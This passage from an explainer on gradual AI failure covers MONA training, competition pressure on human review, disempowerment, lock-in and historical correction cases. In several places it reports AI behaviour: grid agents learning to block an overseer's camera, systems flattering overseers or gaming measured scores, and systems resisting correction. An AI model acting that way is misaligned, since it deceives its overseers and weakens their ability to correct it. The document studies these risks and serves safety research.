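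MONA also reduces performance somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016 against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such moves. The final score in Go shows whether a strange move was good, but excellent numbers don't show whether a strange plan for a city is brilliant or exploits the measurements. Some of the measured performance lost with MONA is therefore not real improvement.

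How much performance is lost also depends on how well the overseer can judge. In the grid, the researchers made the approval less accurate by adding random noise. With a lot of noise, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to do the task. Counting rewards a few more steps ahead restored its performance without leading it to cheat, but an agent that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. The researchers could find the range that worked because they could see the whole grid, whereas a city would have to guess how much weight to give later results.

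Finally, MONA does not prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as telling the overseer what they want to hear. Unlike Drexler's conditional advice, it rewards a system for winning approval. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the system explain its actions might make such tricks more likely. They recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgment, and AI critics are an obvious candidate.

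They also advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. The imagined city, for example, might approve two months of changes to patrols instead of a ten-year reform. Good critics could let the city approve larger steps, but the mayor's office would first need to test how often it catches flaws in plans of that size with the critics' help. It would need to repeat the test whenever the planning service had trained on the office's decisions.

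## Would competition leave people time to judge and to correct mistakes?

Reading a plan, hearing from critics and trying it in one district all take time. If the imagined city spends two months judging each plan while a neighbouring city adopts its plans at once, employers and taxpayers may move to the neighbour, and the careful mayor may have to hurry or lose office. Drexler and Christiano disagree about whether such pressure would remove human judgment from the most important decisions.

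### Speed in tactics and in strategy

Drexler accepts that competition will force rivals to use AI for decisions it makes better than people, counting both speed and quality. In missile defence and high-frequency trading, for example, a slow human would lose. But he thinks people have both the time and a good reason to compare options when deciding strategy, because the stakes are higher, there is less hurry and the criteria may be ambiguous.

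Drexler argues that people can deliberate slowly about a strategy that allows a very fast response. His example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades and which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. People can also revise a long-term strategy as circumstances change, so adopting one need not commit them for long. He expects that few surprises would require a completely new strategy faster than people could choose one. He calls the arguments that competition would make leaders give up strategic control "surprisingly weak". He expects leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because handing over higher and higher decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

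In Christiano's 2021 story, leaders keep their authority, but it doesn't save them. The US government's top priority is a boom at least as fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the US irrelevant. People still adopt safety rules, but they can tell which proposals would make the country less competitive, and they strongly prefer the ones that wouldn't. A pause long enough for experts to work out what the factories are doing would make the country less competitive, whatever its other merits.

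Christiano and Drexler therefore differ about whether careful judgment takes so much time that people who exercise it would lose to competitors who don't. Drexler treats choosing as quick once AI systems have prepared good options. In Christiano's story, people would first have to understand the options, which takes longer as the plans become more complicated.

How much reviewing plans slows a country down depends on how long a review takes compared with carrying out the plan. Suppose two countries each carry out a series of plans, and every completed plan doubles a country's output (the figures are invented). The hasty country starts each plan immediately, and the careful country reviews it for a month first.

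| Time to carry out a plan | Period | Doublings, hasty country | Doublings, careful country | Careful country's output compared with the hasty one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 11 years | 12 | 11 | 1/2 |
| 1 month | 1 year | 12 | 6 | 1/64 |

In the first case, the careful country takes eleven years to fall to half its rival's size, which leaves time to negotiate. In the second, the careful country becomes insignificant within a year, although each review takes no longer than before. Christiano guessed that the change from a slightly strange world to runaway technological growth would take between 3 and 30 years, and he set his story near the fast end. He said the story would be much less scary if the change were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

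A defender of Drexler could reply that the careful country should review the next plan while it carries out the current one. If the review takes no longer than the work, the country loses no time. Drexler makes a similar suggestion for AI research, where he thinks people can guide and monitor the work from outside its central loop. But reviewing in parallel requires people to judge a plan before they know how the last one turned out. A mayor could do that by foresight, but would have to wait to judge by results. Drexler also suggests that leaders in a hurry could make a gut choice from a menu, which takes almost no time but checks very little. Leaders might therefore keep their authority, as he expects, but read less of what they approve in order to compete.

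It may also be hard to separate tactics from strategy. Sending a patrol car to a certain street tonight is a tactical decision, and closing the front desks is a strategic one. But an AI dispatcher that makes ten thousand small decisions a week could largely withdraw the police from one district without anyone having proposed it, and without the mayor, who makes the strategic decisions, having considered it.

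### Can competition alone displace people's ends?

In Christiano's story, competition mainly stops people from switching off systems that already pursue the wrong thing. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks it could also push companies to hand management over to AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines AI software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers and turns out to be able to do almost their whole job. Companies that don't let the software take over that work fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too fast for regulators to follow.

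In one version of the story, governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules, attract the companies and see their economies boom. The stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose significance. Goods are so cheap that nobody can easily prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

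Critch varies which jobs AI takes first and whether the banks adapt, but the story ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, correcting or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because other companies would carry on.

Christiano objected that an automated company whose AI really served its shareholders would also trade fast and invest heavily, but would then give the shareholders the proceeds. He thought that looking after people would cost such a company very little. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while others saved 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, at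 about 31%.

Critch replied with a story about a board and its AI chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the AI can learn what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano thought that an AI was plainly misaligned if it kept its board content while drifting from what the board wanted, so he believed better alignment would solve the problem. But the board in Critch's story chose to give up the meetings because they took too long, and the careful country might make the same choice.

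Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let such a race run to the end. In 2021 he noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers are few enough to bargain and rich enough to be cautious and still stay ahead of everyone else. If their AI advisers did not lie about a coming catastrophe, the leaders would learn that they were about to die too. Shulman therefore expected them to treat the danger more like nuclear war than like climate change. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

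Shulman's argument is strong when advisers can forecast a catastrophe, but weaker when people slowly lose something they value, because leaders then have no deadline for acting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of this kind. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work, other states could become less responsive too, even if elections continue.

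Companies and countries that insist on close human oversight would fall behind those that don't. Politicians might still pass laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would keep formal authority but lose real authority. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could make up for another's failure. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them.

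Critics responded that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that aligned AI could make better decisions than people, who are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerged. Another critic expected people to insist on AI that is honest with them, because running an organization with AI that lies to its owners is an obvious way to lose power. Honest AI advisers would tell people where things were heading, and people could then vote for a change or take a rogue company to court.

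One reply was that honest, detailed warnings about climate change have not produced enough action. Advisers can tell each government that everyone would be better off slowing down, but a government that slows down alone still falls behind. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that competition can cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned with them. Honest advice would help most when people haven't noticed what they are losing, as with plan B, and least when they have noticed but would fall behind if they stopped.

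More recently, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest movements, backlash and conflict, perhaps before AI is very powerful, because people act on what they expect. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank will fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He has good historical reasons to expect resistance, but it may not correct the mistake. Residents who protested against AI in general might get a human planner who kept the front desks closed. And if countries respond differently, as Jedlička also expects, a backlash in one could be an opportunity for another.

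### Have people corrected such mistakes before?

At the end of 2019, an early critic of the gradual-failure scenario argued that people usually notice when a new method is solving the wrong problem. The critic's example was George Dantzig, the mathematician who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to many kinds of planning problem. Dantzig later had an IBM computer plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever was on the plan. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The critic saw the same pattern in computing generally, where people tried computers on everything, kept them for the problems they solved well, and still cared about love and justice.

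But Dantzig judged by foresight. The computer only recommended a menu, and he could see that it was bad before he ate anything. The mayor also receives only recommendations, but plan B looks much more sensible than 500 gallons of vinegar. Someone else replied to the critic that AI runs perhaps 90% of the economy in the scenario, and that history offers little precedent for such a world.

The critic also saw no sign of the failure in 2019, although machine learning was already in wide use. This objection is weaker now that AI models have learned to game their scores, but nobody has shown a similar drift in a whole society. Finally, the critic asked why ease of measurement should matter more than the technology's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge datasets and poor grasp of causes. One answer was that developers would probably overcome those weaknesses, but seemed most likely to fail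 at making systems do what people mean and not just what they measure.

Large institutions have also corrected harmful targets, though more slowly than Dantzig. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff quotas for selling extra products to customers, aiming for eight per household. Under this pressure, some employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the quotas in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. In September 2016 the city and federal regulators imposed penalties of $185 million over roughly two million possibly unauthorized accounts. The bank abolished the quotas on 1 October. It later raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million, and in a 2020 settlement it admitted misconduct going back to 2002.

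Several things made this correction possible. Some customers received fees and letters about accounts they had never opened, so evidence reached people the bank did not control. Employees could tell a reporter what was happening, and an outside authority could sue. The branches could operate without quotas, so the bank could drop them within weeks. Even so, the practice lasted about 14 years. The bank had fired about 5,300 employees for it, but their replacements faced the same pressure as long as the quotas remained.

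Plan B would leave less evidence. A victim who gives up on an online form gets no letter about the unrecorded crime, and an AI service has no disgruntled employees to call a newspaper. The city would need other sources of evidence, such as a survey of victims run by an office that the police don't control. It would also have to stop choosing plans by reported crime, because a new supplier would face the same incentive as the old one, just as new staff at the bank would have.

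### What would make a mistake permanent?

*Lock-in* is a situation that people can no longer reverse. Clarke describes five ways the gradual failure could lead to it. Anyone who stops using the systems while others continue loses out to competitors. People lobby against regulation because they profit from the systems. People honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills needed to replace them. And the systems may resist correction.

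The first three can delay a correction for a long time. Favorable figures make the disagreement worse, because defenders of the current policy can cite them. According to Clarke, reported crime in New York was down 80% in one year under CompStat, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was only about 40%. A critic could argue that CompStat's success had been exaggerated, but a defender could answer that 40% was still a large improvement.

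Dependence and resistance are more likely to make the failure permanent. To illustrate dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to refute the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity. The imagined city would face a smaller version of this problem if it had closed its own planning office and its police no longer knew how to organize patrols.

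Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first and gave them guns. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, so each chief had a strong reason to trade, even if limiting trade would have been better for the Māori as a whole. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori, and by 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future.

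This case shows how choices that make sense for each group can leave all of them with less control. But the British had interests of their own throughout, so they resemble the influence-seeking systems in Part II of *What failure looks like* more than a service that writes patrol plans and stops. Clarke expects bounded services to resist correction less than general AI would. If a police service only had to minimize complaints by the end of the day, it would have no reason to run a long campaign to convince people that complaining was pointless. It might still offer better protection to people who didn't complain.

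The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that bounded services might not last. Companies and governments each have a lot to gain from building systems that make long-term plans in the real world, even if everyone eventually suffers as a result. Rohin Shah thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Drexler's services would reduce resistance as long as people kept them bounded, but they would not reduce dependence and might increase it because they are so convenient.

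It is unclear whether faster change would help or hurt. Clarke suggests that people would have responded more strongly to climate change if its effects had appeared sooner. If AI caused harm quickly, people might likewise agree sooner that something was wrong, but have less time to fix it. He recommends describing the likely early warning signs in advance. The city, for example, could decide now to suspend a plan if the share of crimes that victims report falls by more than five percentage points. The mayor would then not have to win an argument about what the figures meant while neighbouring cities were reporting good results.

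### Would better AI repair the damage?

Shah somewhat expected people to avoid the gradual failure by default. He thought Christiano's scenario assumed that human reasoning would stay about as powerful as it is now, whereas people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. The experiments with AI critics give this some support, since debates helped people correct false beliefs. But more capable AI also makes plans harder to understand, so people's reasoning has to improve at least as fast as the plans become more complicated. People would also have to choose AI tools that improve their reasoning over tools that only make them feel well informed, which is again the problem of helping Bob decide how to vote.

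A similar difficulty applies to Shulman's argument that people would use partly aligned AI to build better AI and undo earlier damage. One commenter replied that an AI with somewhat wrong aims might also pursue the wrong goal when asked to repair the damage. People would be safe if they could check its repairs, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along.

That reply is too pessimistic about repairs that people can test on known cases. Suppose an AI system designs a new survey of crime victims. The city could try it on victims whose cases are already on record and see how many mention those crimes. An AI system's plan to restore residents' trust over ten years would be much harder to test. Shulman's argument therefore works best early on, while people still have some reliable facts to test the repairs against.

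Economists' work on principals and agents gives another reason for optimism, because a cleverer agent need not leave the principal worse off. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the city always gains when the service understands more of its plans, if nothing else changes. The trouble starts if a cleverer service also writes plans that the mayor's office finds harder to understand. Suppose the best plan is worth 100 to the city, and the share of plans the service understands rises from 50% to 95% while the share the office understands falls from 50% to 10%:

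| Overlap of interests | City's gain before | City's gain after |
|---|---|---|
| Close (α = 0.9) | 73 | 87 |
| Poor (α = 0.3) | 58 | 36 |

The city gains from the cleverer service if their interests closely match, even though its office understands far less, but it loses more than a third of what it had if they match poorly. An office that couldn't tell which case applied could insist on plans simple enough to understand. Those plans would probably have worse forecast results than the neighbouring city's, and the mayor would have to defend the difference to voters.
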